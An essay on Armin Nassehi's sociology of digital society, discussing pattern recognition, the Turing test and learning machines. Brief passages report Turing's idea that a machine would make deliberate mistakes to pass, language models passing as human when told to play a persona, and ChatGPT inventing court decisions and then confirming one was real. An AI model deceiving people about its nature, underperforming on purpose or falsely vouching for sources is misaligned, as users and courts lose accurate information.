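# Armin Nassehi on learning machines and artificial intelligence as pattern recognition

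## Why Nassehi treats pattern recognition as a social matter

Armin Nassehi (born 1960) is a German sociologist at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. He published his theory of digital society in German as *Muster* (2019) and in English, translated by Mirko Wittwar, as *Patterns* (2024). He uses "pattern" to mean a regularity in data or behaviour that the people producing it usually do not see. Nassehi argues that modern society is full of such regularities, and that digital technology spread because it makes them visible and usable. He discusses artificial intelligence as part of this argument, most directly in two of the book's nine chapters, "Functioning Technology" and "Learning Technology", which both rely on the account of society in the earlier chapters.

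Nassehi first tried out the idea in a lecture in Berlin in December 2017 and finished the manuscript in April 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His brief preface to the English edition, dated November 2023, does not discuss language models. Readers have to infer the book's implications for them from its general argument, which is primarily about society and only secondarily about machines.

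### The question and the method

Studies of digitalization usually begin with the technology and go on to its consequences, such as lost jobs or weaker privacy. Nassehi does not deny these consequences, but he objects that such studies take digitalization as given, treating it as an independent variable. One of his examples is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. *Wer hat die digitale Deutungshoheit* (Rolf 2020) presents Zuboff and Nassehi as offering two competing narratives of the digital transformation.

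Nassehi asks what social problem digitalization solves, and calls this its "reference problem." He first sets aside existing beliefs about digitalization, including any definition of it. Then he asks what made the society in which the technology succeeded receptive to it. He infers what the problem was, and in what sense the technology solves it, only from the fit between the technology and that society. He uses the notation of a mathematical function, y = f(x), to stress that both the problem and the solution could have been different. A solution in his sense lets things go on, with one step connecting to the next, but does not necessarily leave anyone better off.

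Radio, one of Nassehi's examples, required centralized states, the idea that one could reach a whole population, and things to say to it. The audience did not exist yet, but social conditions had to make one not too unlikely. A technology can create the demand it meets, as the railway did in North America, but only where conditions already favour it.

Nassehi's method risks being circular. He writes that digitality would have disappeared long ago if it had not suited society, but if survival is the only evidence of fit, then every surviving technology fits by definition. Dittmar and Kirschsieper (2020), in *Theorie der digitalen Gesellschaft*, doubt that his argument explains how digital technology established itself, though they grant that his explanation is functional, not causal. They also point out that he doesn't mention Bettina Heintz, whose 1993 book had already traced the historical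 changes that made the computer thinkable. To avoid the circularity, Nassehi needs evidence that the problem existed before the machines did, and he offers some.

### Digital before computers

His answer is that the reference problem of digitalization is "the complexity and, above all, the regularity of ...". Complexity and regularity sound like opposites, and understanding how they fit together requires some systems theory. In this theory, the sociology of Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), society consists of communications and not of people.

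On this account, premodern societies had a single hierarchical order that looked the same from every position in it. Modern society has split into fields such as the economy, law, politics and science, each with its own logic, which Luhmann called functional differentiation. Each field sorts the world by a binary code, a distinction with two values: paying or not paying in the economy, legal or illegal in law, true or untrue in science. *Die Brutalität der Codes* (Lindemann 2020), from a symposium on the book in *Soziologische Revue*, gives the example of buying a sausage. The buyer is hungry and thinks about the sausage, but only the payment matters in the economy. The code also applies to theft, since the offence consists in not having paid. The same thing can also appear in several fields at once. A book is an argument in science and an article with a price in the economy, and no central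 authority decides which view takes precedence.

The overall order of society therefore became hard to see, but it remained. People still choose partners, shop and travel in regular ways, and tabulating the characteristics of a sample of married couples will reveal correlations that the couples themselves would put down to personal choice. Nassehi dates the first discovery of such patterns to the public statistics of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when the emerging nation states counted their populations to plan such things as food supplies and sewers. In a sentence that Dittmar and Kirschsieper quote, he credits data processing to the centralization of rule in nation states, not to the computer. He places a second discovery in the middle of the twentieth century, when reformers tried to open the education system to excluded groups and ran into social structures that resisted them.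 The third discovery of these patterns has come with digital technology.

Nassehi can call nineteenth-century statistics digital because he uses the word to mean putting features of the world into countable form so that they can be combined, which does not require a computer. Heilmann (2020), in a review for the *Zeitschrift für Theoretische Soziologie*, objects that a definition this wide covers both a clerk's handwritten table and a self-learning algorithm, and gives no way to tell them apart. That is a real weakness for anyone who wants to know what is new about machines that learn. But the history does answer the charge of circularity, because states needed to find patterns in their populations long before anyone had an electronic machine to do it with.

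Nassehi also has a more ambitious reason, based on binary codes, for saying that modern society was digital before computers. He thinks the extreme simplicity of a binary code allows a field to grow so varied. Scientists can disagree endlessly about theories and methods because they all refer their disputes to the question of what is true. Computers also build an enormous variety of forms from one simple distinction, between 0 and 1. Nassehi infers a kinship between the technology and the structure of society, and concludes that a society built differently would have had no use for digital technology.

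Critics have found this argument from codes easy to dispute. Dittmar and Kirschsieper find the argument from counting entirely convincing, if almost trivial, since anyone with a lot to calculate can make good use of a computer. They find the supposed kinship between social and digital codes much less convincing. A code anchors a social field, they argue, because everything in the field must refer back to it. Zeros and ones don't anchor software in this way, since programmers can build anything on them. Lindemann adds that the codes of social fields always have meaning, unlike technical codes. Heilmann points out that distinctions such as loving or not loving, or the religious one between the immanent and the transcendent, produce no countable units. He finds the idea plausible only for payment, and even there he thinks data analysis does the opposite of what the code does. Once a customer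 has paid, everyone can forget why, which is what Luhmann thought made money useful. The analyst wants to recover the connections that the payment allowed people to forget.

The history Nassehi gives is also evidence against the kinship. The early statisticians found their patterns with pencil and paper, in decimal numbers. They counted and compared, as computers do, but without using binary arithmetic. His claims about pattern recognition depend only on the argument from counting, so they are little affected if the argument from codes fails.

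On that basis he calls digitalization a "sociological project". The people who run it work for companies, states, police forces, the military and planning offices. They are not sociologists, but like empirical sociologists, they look for an order in people's conduct that those people do not notice, and then use it.

### From a purchase to an offer

A shopping platform is the easiest place to see how this works in practice. Philipps (2020) observes in *Die Gesellschaft in digital erzeugten Daten verdoppelt*, another contribution to the symposium, that Nassehi takes his examples from everyday situations, such as choosing music or buying things online, and hardly ever from sociological studies.

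Suppose a customer buys a small tent in May. For the economy, the transaction is complete when she has paid. The platform, however, keeps a record of the item, the price, the time, the delivery address and the pages she looked at beforehand. Nassehi calls this doubling, meaning that the world now exists a second time, as data. The second version contains much less than the first. The record doesn't show that the customer has just separated from her husband and wants to sleep outdoors for a week. Lindemann remarks that doubling works by reducing things to their measurable properties, a step that Nassehi does not state explicitly.

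The platform then relates her record to millions of others. People who buy a small tent in spring after looking at hiking boots may turn out to be unusually likely to buy a water filter within six weeks. These customers have never met, and few would think of themselves as a group, but they form one as a pattern in the data. Finally, the operators translate the pattern back into their own question of who should see an advertisement for water filters. Whether the customer accepts or ignores the offer, her response goes into the next round of data. These steps match Nassehi's general definition of the digital, quoted by Philipps, as a doubling of the world in data, with the technical means to relate the data to one another and to translate the result back to particular questions.

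According to Dittmar and Kirschsieper, Nassehi acknowledges in his chapter on privacy that platforms' use of data differs from the older statistics in two ways. State planners were interested in the average person, while platforms want to reach individual customers or special groups. And those interested in the data are now often businesses whose models depend on what people leave behind in ordinary life.

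The platform can sell water filters to tent buyers without knowing why they want them. Heilmann objects more generally that Nassehi equates statistical correlations with social theory. A correlation does not explain anyone's conduct, he says, and sociological theory begins only when someone tries to explain the pattern. The objection is sound, and it narrows what the phrase "sociological project" can mean. Digital pattern recognition does the descriptive part of a sociologist's work, often very well, but not the explanatory part.

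Platforms today usually leave the middle step, the search for the pattern, to a learning machine, which derives its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. On Nassehi's account, these examples are traces of social life. A machine that predicts purchases succeeds because customers behave regularly, and if they bought at random, no amount of computing power would help. A good prediction is therefore as much a finding about the customers as an achievement of the engineers. Society also determines how predictions are used. A probability of 0.3 that someone will buy a filter is useful only if a person or organization has a decision that depends on it, and the field in which they decide sets the criterion, such as whether an advertisement pays or whether a suspicion justifies a search.

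The same reasoning applies to language models, since they learn from texts that people wrote for one another, but not to every learning machine. A system trained on protein measurements finds regularities that no society produced, even if a drug company's interests determine how they are later used.

### Who decides what counts as a pattern

The story of the tent leaves out work that Philipps considers decisive. Before any group of customers could emerge from the data, someone had to decide whether a "customer" is an account or a household, whether returned goods count as purchases, and whether the period should be six weeks or six months. With other choices, the tent buyers might not have stood out as a group, and a different group might have appeared instead.

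Philipps makes the point about research, where large data sets are full of noise that researchers can deal with only by first filtering, cutting and delimiting the data. In automated text analysis, for example, they rely on linguistic theories, statistics of language and methods of classification. These prior assumptions help define what kinds of pattern they can find. Sociologists face a further difficulty because the platforms own the data. They usually have to work with what a company lets them download and decide afterwards which entries they can treat as traces of the conduct that interests them. Ingenuity sometimes helps, as in a 2012 study Philipps mentions, whose author used plagiarism-detection software to characterize types of organization in social movements.

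Nassehi concedes part of this. According to Philipps, he writes that an analyst must establish how the data relate to the world before looking for patterns in them, and must always understand how society makes sense of the data. Nassehi goes further in his introduction, where he says that digitalization is sociological because it "recognizes or generates latent patterns". The German original also has "or". But he does not say how to choose the filters or how to tell a recognized pattern from a generated one, and Philipps is right that these questions remain open.

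Filters do not make patterns arbitrary, because people who rely on those patterns can still be wrong. A platform that sorts its customers badly will sell fewer water filters. But a platform that shows water filters to tent buyers all summer will find in autumn that tent buyers bought a lot of them, a pattern its own search helped to produce. It cannot tell from its data alone how many would have bought them unprompted. In *Mustern oder netzwerken*, Scheffer (2020) leaves it to empirical research to determine how far digital technology recognizes patterns and how far it produces them. That seems right, though the answer will differ from one use to the next. A platform can test it, for instance, by withholding the offer from some tent buyers at random.

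*Conjuring a Sense of Order* (Besser 2025, in the journal *KulturPoetik*) examines the concept of pattern as a "figure of knowledge" in Nassehi's theory. A worry similar to Philipps's about data applies to the concept itself. A theorist who looks at marriage, shopping and nineteenth-century sewers through one concept will see what they have in common, but some of the likeness may come from the concept. Nassehi is especially open to this suspicion because he defines the digital so broadly.

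### Divided knowledge about persons

Lindemann objects mainly to what happens to people once the data exist. Functional differentiation, she argues, depends on keeping knowledge about a person divided. Each field, and each organization in it, should have access only to the information relevant there. Otherwise advantages in one field carry over into another, so that wealth turns into political power or the richer party wins in court because it is richer. She traces the idea to Luhmann, who in the 1960s described freedom and dignity as limits that the political system sets for itself so that it does not take over people's whole horizon of experience. Later writers, including Lindemann, applied it to data protection. Companies such as Google and Facebook collect data that permit conclusions about a person's health, politics, finances and family together. This combines knowledge that the fields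 had kept apart and undermines the structure that, according to Nassehi, digital technology fits so well.

Nassehi makes a similar observation, that data cut across all the fields, but he is much less worried. In a passage that Lindemann quotes, he says that reducing individuals in certain situations to mere carriers of information "enormously" increases their degrees of freedom. He thinks the alternative would be worse, because if people had to take part in society as complete bodily persons, women would be confined to being women in every situation, and Black people to the colour of their skin. A cashier, for example, needs to care only whether the customer can pay.

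Lindemann rejects the contrast. She replies that regarding someone as a whole human being means not reducing her to being a woman, which is why movements against discrimination have appealed to the equal freedom and dignity of human beings. Her example is the labour movement, which won shorter working hours in the name of human rights when the economy threatened to absorb workers' lives completely. She also notes that people suffer discrimination in everyday life, whatever place systems theory assigns them.

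The two positions are closer than they look, and the example of the tent buyer shows how they differ. Nassehi's cashier leaves her free because the cashier knows so little about her. Her freedom comes from many people each dealing with a small part of her life, without seeing the parts the others deal with. If one company holds her purchases, searches, movements and messages, it may be able to infer the separation she has told nobody about. Nassehi could reply that the company still does not see a whole person and uses its records only to sell things. That reply works only while the records stay where they are and nobody else uses them, and Nassehi himself names prosecuting authorities and the military among those who practise digital pattern recognition. His claim about freedom therefore depends on what different parties know about a person staying separate, which is the condition Lindemann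 identified. Learning machines make this condition harder to meet, because they can infer from one kind of data what a person disclosed only in another setting or never disclosed.

Systems theorists disagree about whether functional differentiation is actually giving way. Scheffer contrasts Nassehi, who thinks digitalization intensifies an existing order, with Dirk Baecker of the University of Witten/Herdecke, who sees digital networks running across the old fields and a new epoch beginning. Dittmar and Kirschsieper regret that Nassehi's method, which examines only the conditions of digital technology, keeps him from asking about such effects. They add that it matters considerably who discovers society and with what interest. A health ministry and an advertising company can find the same pattern and use it quite differently.

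Despite all this, people still hand over their data. According to Philipps's summary, Nassehi thinks they do so because digital applications work and make everyday life somewhat less complex, and that users put up with the other uses of their data in return.

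## Why working technology is accepted, and what the Turing test shows

Few people make up their minds about digitalization before giving an app their data, and Nassehi thinks they don't need to. He writes near the end of the chapter "Functioning Technology" that "what is convincing about technical solutions is that they function", a sentence Philipps quotes. In the book's introduction, he had already named the "technicity" of digital technology, its character as technology, as one reason for its success.

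Reviewers have paid little attention to this chapter. Dittmar and Kirschsieper's *Theorie der digitalen Gesellschaft* covers it and the next chapter in half a sentence. *Digital Society as Pattern Recognition*, Ulyana Belyaeva's 2026 Russian review of the English edition, discusses it at greater length.

### Agreement that nobody has to reach

As Belyaeva explains, Nassehi relies here on Luhmann's thesis that technology reduces the need for agreement. People who want to act together usually have to settle what they are doing, whether it is worth doing and what might come of it, which takes time and can fail. A working device makes much of this unnecessary. Ten drivers who disagree about traffic policy and distrust technology companies to different degrees can all follow the same navigation app without knowing how it finds the route. In Belyaeva's summary, digitalization wins operationally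 and not ideologically. She notes that people also use banking apps, recommendation systems and digital assistants for a concrete result, so the technology has often spread before anyone discusses it properly.

Luhmann's idea of technology helps to explain why people accept technology that works. Dickel (2022), in *Der kybernetische Blick und seine Grenzen*, quotes his remark that technology couples completely different kinds of elements: a physical signal may trigger a communication, and a communication may lead a brain to make someone pull a lever. These couplings hold whether or not the people involved see the same meaning in them.

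The thesis explains why people keep using digital technology despite years of criticism, which should have reduced its use if people used it because they approved of it. Philipps observes that people now grow up knowing how much surveillance and commerce depend on their data, but hardly change what they do because their habits are stronger. He also expects younger users to encrypt or garble their data more often, helped by a growing market in tools for doing so. They would keep using the technology without accepting what others do with it, and the patterns in the data would become harder to find.

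The thesis is weaker where the user and the person affected are different people. A credit-scoring system may work very well for a bank, but an applicant it turns down never chose to use it and gained no convenience from it. Belyaeva herself lists refused loans, police attention and blocked accounts among the ways data return to people's lives. Lindemann adds that companies and state agencies such as intelligence services do much to establish these technologies, since only large organizations can build the infrastructure. According to Lindemann, Nassehi overlooks this although he has studied organizations himself. A customer whose bank has closed its last branch will use the app whether or not it convinces her. The fact that a technology works therefore explains why people who have a choice seldom ask for a debate first, but it explains much less about people on whom an organization imposes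 the technology.

### Low thresholds and hidden workings

One section of the chapter is titled "Low-level technology" in English, by which Nassehi means technology that is easy to start using. His German word is *niedrigschwellig*, "low-threshold", which Germans use for an advice centre that people can visit without an appointment. The English title may mislead readers who know about computers, because programmers call a language low-level when it is close to the hardware and therefore hard to use.

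In his introduction, Nassehi shows how far the threshold for using a computer has fallen. After graduating in 1985, he bought his first computer from hobbyists in Bielefeld because an original IBM machine was far beyond his means. It had two floppy-disk drives and no hard disk. He loaded the operating system from one disk and the word processor from another, and the first time he wanted italics he had to insert a third. He wrote *Muster* in files that he could open on any device, including a phone.

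The machinery behind the screen grew far more complicated in the same period. Belyaeva describes an asymmetry in which the deeper the computation is, the simpler the user's contact with it has to be. Users see a button, a route or a rating, but not the data, models, assumptions and classifications behind it. Cars have changed in a similar way. As a student around 1980, Nassehi earned money repairing Beetles and Citroëns, but on his present car he can change only the tyres and the wiper blades.

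Technology can also become invisible in its products. Nassehi typed his student essays on a Robotron 202, an East German electric typewriter that put every mistake straight onto the paper. He could cover mistakes with a correction strip, but the corrections were visible. For his diploma thesis, he paid a typing bureau that let him correct a proof before the final printout, so the corrections left no trace. Word processors later made this ordinary. As a side effect, he notes, even a provisional draft now looks finished.

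Dickel thinks that systems theorists miss part of what digital technology hides. He argues that their theory describes an already digital society quite well but overlooks how things become digital. This happens at interfaces, which translate the analog world into data. For example, a patient translates her pain into data when she rates it as six on a clinic's tablet, and the clinic's software works with that number from then on. Dickel wants sociologists to study how a society marks, processes and finally forgets its analog surroundings. Invisibility may still help technology to spread, as Nassehi claims, but users who cannot see the translation cannot object to what it omits.

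### Demonized technology

Nassehi also devotes a section to "demonized technology". Belyaeva does not discuss it, but other parts of the book make his attitude to the critics of technology fairly clear. In the introduction, Nassehi writes that new media typically lead people to idealize older ones. Socrates praised conversation over writing, and later critics complained that television flattened real experience. Dickel reports that Nassehi also differs from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who saw a danger in cybernetics, the science of control and feedback, because it treats both living beings and machines as processors of information. Nassehi is much calmer about this development, which he sees as an example of how modern technology in general makes unlike things comparable.

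Nassehi is probably right that such alarm recurs, but it could still be justified in a given case. Many present critics object to who owns the data and who profits, and are not defending an older medium. Belyaeva finds Nassehi's refusal of alarm productive, but she thinks it weakens his analysis of economic and political power.

Nuclear power is hard to reconcile with the idea that a technology only has to work to be accepted. Germany's last three reactors were producing electricity reliably when their operators shut them down in April 2023, after decades of protest over accidents and waste. Once enough people dispute a technology, they have to reach agreement about it even if it works. Such disputes may be rarer when people can't see how a technology works, but there may also be more room for suspicion when they happen.

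### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing described his test in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which the philosophy journal *Mind* published in 1950. He opens with the question of whether machines can think, but almost at once drops it and proposes a game instead. To answer the question, he would have to define "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from ordinary usage, he would be settling the matter by opinion poll, which he calls absurd.

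Three people play the game at first: a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Answers are typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. Turing then replaces his original question with the question of whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part.

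Typed communication separates physical from intellectual abilities. Turing did not want to penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions.

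Turing considers the objection that a machine might produce the right words and feel nothing. He replies that nobody has direct access to another person's thinking either. People rely instead on the polite convention that everyone thinks, and he sees no reason to demand more of a machine.

Nassehi discusses the test in a section called "Invisible technology and the Turing test". Belyaeva, Philipps and Lindemann do not report what he says about it, but his general account suggests how invisible technology and the test are connected. Turing's interrogator, like any user of a digital device, sees a simple surface but not what produces the output. A machine passes when nothing on that surface draws attention to the fact that it is a machine. On this reading, the test measures how well a technology functions in a conversation, not whether it thinks. That would fit Belyaeva's account of the chapter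 on learning machines, in which Nassehi replaces the question of whether a machine thinks with the questions of which social processes come to depend on its selections and how anyone can be responsible under those conditions.

Dickel argues that machines can count as social actors if an interface registers them as speaking or writing. In Turing's test, the teleprinter does this for the machine. It also reduces the human players to typed text, so the set-up partly produces the equality between person and machine.

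### A Turing test with language models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran Turing's three-player game with language models and published the results in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Nassehi did not use their experiment himself, but it can serve as a test of his argument. They recruited 284 participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online platform for paid studies. In each round, an interrogator spent five minutes exchanging text messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would choose the program half the time.

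Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of its games when the researchers had instructed it to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 was taken for the human in 56 per cent, which was not significantly different from chance. The figure was 21 per cent for GPT-4o, which was not given a character to play, and 23 per cent for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

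Strictly speaking, only Llama was indistinguishable from a person, since interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real human beside it. GPT-4.5 is unlikely to have been more human than a person, so its score must reflect how the interrogators expected a person to sound. Without a character to play, it won only 36 per cent of its games. A description of whom to imitate doubled its success rate, although the model and presumably whatever capacity for thought it had or lacked were the same in both conditions.

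The experiment supports reading the test as a measure of functioning. People who were looking for a machine failed to identify it, although they had only five minutes and most were not experts. The results don't show how the models produced their answers or whether anything in that process counts as thought. Turing could still reply that people judge one another on similar evidence, but they normally do so over years and in person, which his game excludes by design.

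The results also show that technology can be invisible in two ways, which the section title does not distinguish. It can hide how it works, as a navigation app does from people who know they are using an app, or it can hide that a machine is there at all, as the winning models did. Only the first kind matters for Nassehi's explanation of why technology spreads. GPT-4o lost about four games in five, yet it was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which a great many people used daily without mistaking it for a person.

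### The privilege of making mistakes

Nassehi's sentence about convincing solutions comes from the chapter's last section, "The privilege of making mistakes". Reviewers have not taken up that section's argument either, but the sentence has a consequence for mistakes whatever else he says there. If people accept a device only because it works, an error removes their only reason to accept it. Nobody keeps a pocket calculator that adds wrongly. People have more latitude, since a bookkeeper who gets a sum wrong can explain how it happened and promise to check next time, and her employer has other reasons to keep her.

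Turing's machine needs that latitude to win. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds the answer comes back as 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing does not comment on the slip, but later in the paper he says that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. He distinguishes errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to, from errors of conclusion, which arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output and which can occur even when the machine works perfectly.

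This distinction is a problem for the claim that technology convinces by functioning. Users notice most devices mainly when they break down, as when a driver's map freezes at a junction. A language model that invents a source is still producing fluent text, as it always does. The false sentence looks as finished as the true one next to it, much as provisional drafts looked finished on Nassehi's word processor. Users may still find the model convincing because they cannot see that it has failed.

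In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The lawyer who did the research had asked the program whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was. The opposing lawyers discovered the mistake when they could not find the decisions.

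## How learning machines differ from human thinkers

In the preface to the German edition, Nassehi complains that scholars writing about digitalization tend to adopt terms such as "artificial intelligence" uncritically. He does not explain there what is wrong with the term, but he avoids it in the title of his sixth chapter, "Learning Technology". In the chapter's headings, he always qualifies the word "intelligence" as distributed, artificial, bodily or incomplete.

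Nassehi starts with decisions and then turns to abduction, which is reasoning by guessing at an explanation. He next discusses distributed intelligence, the difference between anthropological and technological questions, and the distinction between experience and action. He ends with incompleteness and the body. Reviewers report his conclusions on only a few of these topics. For the others, Luhmann's theory and Nassehi's other writings indicate where he probably stands, but not every step of his argument.

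### What a machine does when it learns

A very small spam filter, an example not taken from Nassehi, shows what "learning" means for a machine. Suppose the filter checks each message for only two features, the words "prize" and "meeting". It records a message containing only "prize" as (1,0) and one containing only "meeting" as (0,1). Baecker describes digitalization as this sort of translation, in which a system turns contrasts and disturbances in its environment into yes-or-no distinctions by its own criteria.

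The filter multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the two results and a further number, the bias. If the total, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, is greater than 0, the filter predicts spam. Both weights and the bias start at 0.

The first message is spam, with features (1,0). Its total is 0, so the filter lets it through, and the user marks it as spam. After a miss, the program adds the message's features to the weights and 1 to the bias, so the weights become (1,0) and the bias 1. The next message is wanted mail, with features (0,1), but the bias alone brings its total to 1, so the filter flags it. After a false alarm, the program subtracts the features from the weights and 1 from the bias, which gives weights of (1,−1) and a bias of 0. The spam's total is now 1 and the wanted message's is −1, so the filter sorts both correctly.

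The programmer wrote only the correction procedure, which goes back to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in the late 1950s, and no rule about prizes or meetings. The user supplied the judgements. The filter has no concept of spam, so if the user had marked the two messages the other way round, the same procedure would have produced weights of (−1,1), and the filter would have flagged messages about meetings just as reliably.

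A language model also learns by correction, but it has billions of weights. In the first phase of training, it predicts the next piece of a text, and the program measures the error as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that followed. If p was 0.5, the error is about 0.7, and if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

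Klein (2023) thinks that machines learn much as people do in a lesson, by recognizing patterns, forming associations and getting feedback. He thinks the two differ in what they learn from, since machines process signals from an environment, while people interpret signs in a world they share with others. Someone who once lost money to a fake lottery reads the word "prize" differently from someone who organizes a school raffle, but a spam filter records the word as 1 for both. The contrast is less sharp for a language model, which uses the surrounding text and can usually tell a raffle from a fraud, though it has no experience of losing money.

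### Decisions

The word "decide" has a more demanding sense in systems theory than when people say that a filter "decides" what is spam. Luhmann took up a remark by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster that people can decide only questions that are in principle undecidable, meaning questions that no calculation can answer.

By this standard the spam filter does not decide anything, since the same weights and the same message always produce the same total. People decided how it would be set up and used. A developer set the threshold at 0. With a threshold of 2, the filter would have let the prize message through. An employer may have decided that the filter should delete messages without anyone looking at them.

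The distinction between calculation and decision matters little to a job applicant whose message disappears, because for her the calculation has replaced a decision. Her case fits Nassehi's interest in what comes to depend on a machine's selections. The distinction is less clear with language models, which usually choose among likely words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. A random draw is not a decision either, but it looks like one to the reader because the answer could have been different.

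### Abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) distinguished three kinds of inference. In deduction, the conclusion follows from the premises. If all mail from an address is spam, the next message from it will be spam too. In induction, someone generalizes from cases. If the last fifty messages from the address were spam, probably all of them are. In abduction, someone forms a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. If a colleague who has only ever written about meetings suddenly offers forty people a prize, there is reason to suspect that a stranger has taken over her account, because that would explain the message.

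*Learning How to Learn*, an article on Peirce and machine learning, links deduction to symbolic AI, in which programmers write out the rules, and induction to neural networks. It explores whether Bayesian reasoning, which updates the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives, could connect the two. Suppose that one account in a thousand is under a stranger's control, that half of such accounts send prize offers, and that only one in ten thousand normal accounts does. After a prize offer, the probability that a stranger controls the account rises from 0.1 per cent to about 83 per cent. The calculation is a very good way to weigh a suspicion, but someone has to have the suspicion first, and Peirce was interested in that step.

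Nassehi discusses this topic under the heading "Abductive machines?" Neither Heilmann nor Philipps reports whether Nassehi thinks machines can reason abductively. Heilmann objects that a correlation explains nothing, which is one reason to doubt that they can, at least for machines like the spam filter. After enough corrections the filter would give the colleague's messages a higher score, but it would never suggest that someone had stolen her password.

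If a user describes the case, a current language model will suggest that the account was stolen, and will usually add a few rival explanations. It may well have acquired this ability by generalizing from other people's hypotheses in texts about stolen accounts, but people also take most of their hypotheses from cases they have heard about. A better reason to doubt that the model performs abduction is that, for Peirce, abduction starts from surprise. During training, an unlikely word produces a large error, which is a kind of surprise, but the program then changes the model's weights and does not look for a reason. The model looks for reasons later, usually because a user has asked. Language models can therefore form the hypotheses that Peirce described, though often a person notices that something needs explaining.

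### Distributed intelligence

Nassehi also puts a question mark after "Distributed intelligence". In 2019, the year his book came out, he wrote about a similar idea in *Unglaubliche Intelligenzen*, an issue of the German magazine Kursbuch that he edited with Peter Felixberger. According to the e-book service BookBeat, his essay starts from the view that any attempt to formalize intelligence as one clear-cut quantity must fail. He then turns from the intelligence of individuals to settings in which varied perspectives produce intelligent solutions.

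On this view, it makes little sense to ask how intelligent the spam filter is by itself. Its results depend on its weights, the user who marks messages and the developer who chose the features. A doctor would likewise achieve much less without laboratories, colleagues and textbooks.

Learning machines can add a perspective to a group, but they can also reduce the number of perspectives if everyone relies on the same machine. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 78 per cent of the time. If all three repeat the same language model's answer, the majority is no more accurate than the model.

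### Anthropological and technological questions

Discussions of artificial intelligence often turn into discussions of what is special about human beings. Nassehi expects this, and writes in his introduction that the debate is certain to influence how people understand human intelligence, "which we label 'natural'". He also agrees with the French sociologist Dominique Cardon, who follows the philosopher Gilbert Simondon in holding that we have to take technology seriously on its own terms. For the spam filter, this would mean asking how it sorts mail and what people can do with the result, rather than the anthropological question of whether it understands mail as a secretary does.

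Nassehi's functional method gives him a reason to distinguish learning machines from human thinkers. If one problem can have several solutions, the solutions need not resemble one another. A secretary and a filter can produce the same sorted inbox, although the secretary reads the messages and the filter adds up numbers. Even in Turing's test, a machine has to resemble a person only in its replies. The sociologist Elena Esposito goes further and shifts attention from intelligence to communication. According to BookBeat's summary of her essay, algorithms became more competent partners in communication once reproducing human intelligence was no longer the aim.

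In *Die Pathologien reiner Rekursivität*, Krönig (2025) defends the anthropological question. He observes that the human subject seems to be losing its distinguishing features one by one. Systems theorists already describe social systems as observers with a kind of memory and an open future, and the debate on artificial intelligence now raises the question of whether thinking and imagination are also no longer exclusively human. Krönig maintains that nothing can replace a personal subject in producing meaning.

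The functional argument shows that a machine can do a task without thinking as people do, but this does not refute him. The secretary also knows why a particular invitation matters to her employer and may move it out of the wrong folder. How much that knowledge matters depends on the task. It hardly matters for sorting bulk advertising, but it may be most of what someone needs to decide which of two apologies to answer first.

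### Experience and action

The heading "Experiencing and acting machines" uses two terms from Luhmann's theory that describe how observers attribute an event, so it need not imply that machines have feelings. Observers treat an event as a system's action if they attribute it to the system, and as its experience if they attribute it to the world outside. A doctor who reports a tumour on a scan counts as experiencing something, because the tumour was there anyway, but she counts as acting when she recommends an operation. Nassehi alludes to the distinction in his introduction when he jokes that action takes place even in an "experience society".

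The attribution of action can change after the event. Suppose a hospital uses a program that marks suspicious shadows on scans. As long as its results are right, the staff treat it as an instrument that registers what is there. When it misses a tumour, the patient's lawyer will look for someone who acted, such as the manufacturer who chose the training images, the hospital that bought the program, or the doctor who relied on it. People may also say that the program itself made the mistake, but its calculations are the same however people describe what happened.

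This approach lets us discuss acting machines without first settling whether they have a will. Its weakness is that attributions can be wrong, as when people blamed storms on angry gods. An attribution has effects only if others accept it and build on it, as courts do. The New York judge who fined two lawyers over invented court decisions attributed the false brief to them and their firm, although ChatGPT had written the false parts. Those involved also have interests in the outcome. A company that says "the algorithm did it" may be describing what happened, but it also shifts blame from the people who chose the algorithm. A sociologist can study how such attributions arise without accepting all of them.

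### The body and incompleteness

Bodies have an awkward place in a theory that treats society as made up only of communications. Lindemann reports that Nassehi contrasts life in its bodily fullness with its digital representation and places the complete human being outside society. She prefers to start from the body, and so from how people are exposed to their surroundings and affected by others. This suggests one clear difference between people and the spam filter. If the filter deletes an invitation to a job interview, the user may lose months of income and sleep badly, while the filter at most receives a correction of 1.

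It is less certain that intelligence requires a body. People learn what "hot" and "heavy" mean partly by touching and lifting things, and they often notice that something is wrong before they can say why. But language models have learned to use both words correctly from text alone, so a body may matter less for giving correct answers than for caring whether they are correct.

By contrast, people and machines share incompleteness. A learning machine's rule is always provisional. The filter's rule fits the two messages it has seen, but a third message containing both words, (1,1), scores 0 and gets through. If it is spam, the program changes the weights to (2,0) and the bias to 1, which makes the filter again flag the wanted message about a meeting. One more correction, to (2,−1) and 0, gets all three right, but a fourth message may require another.

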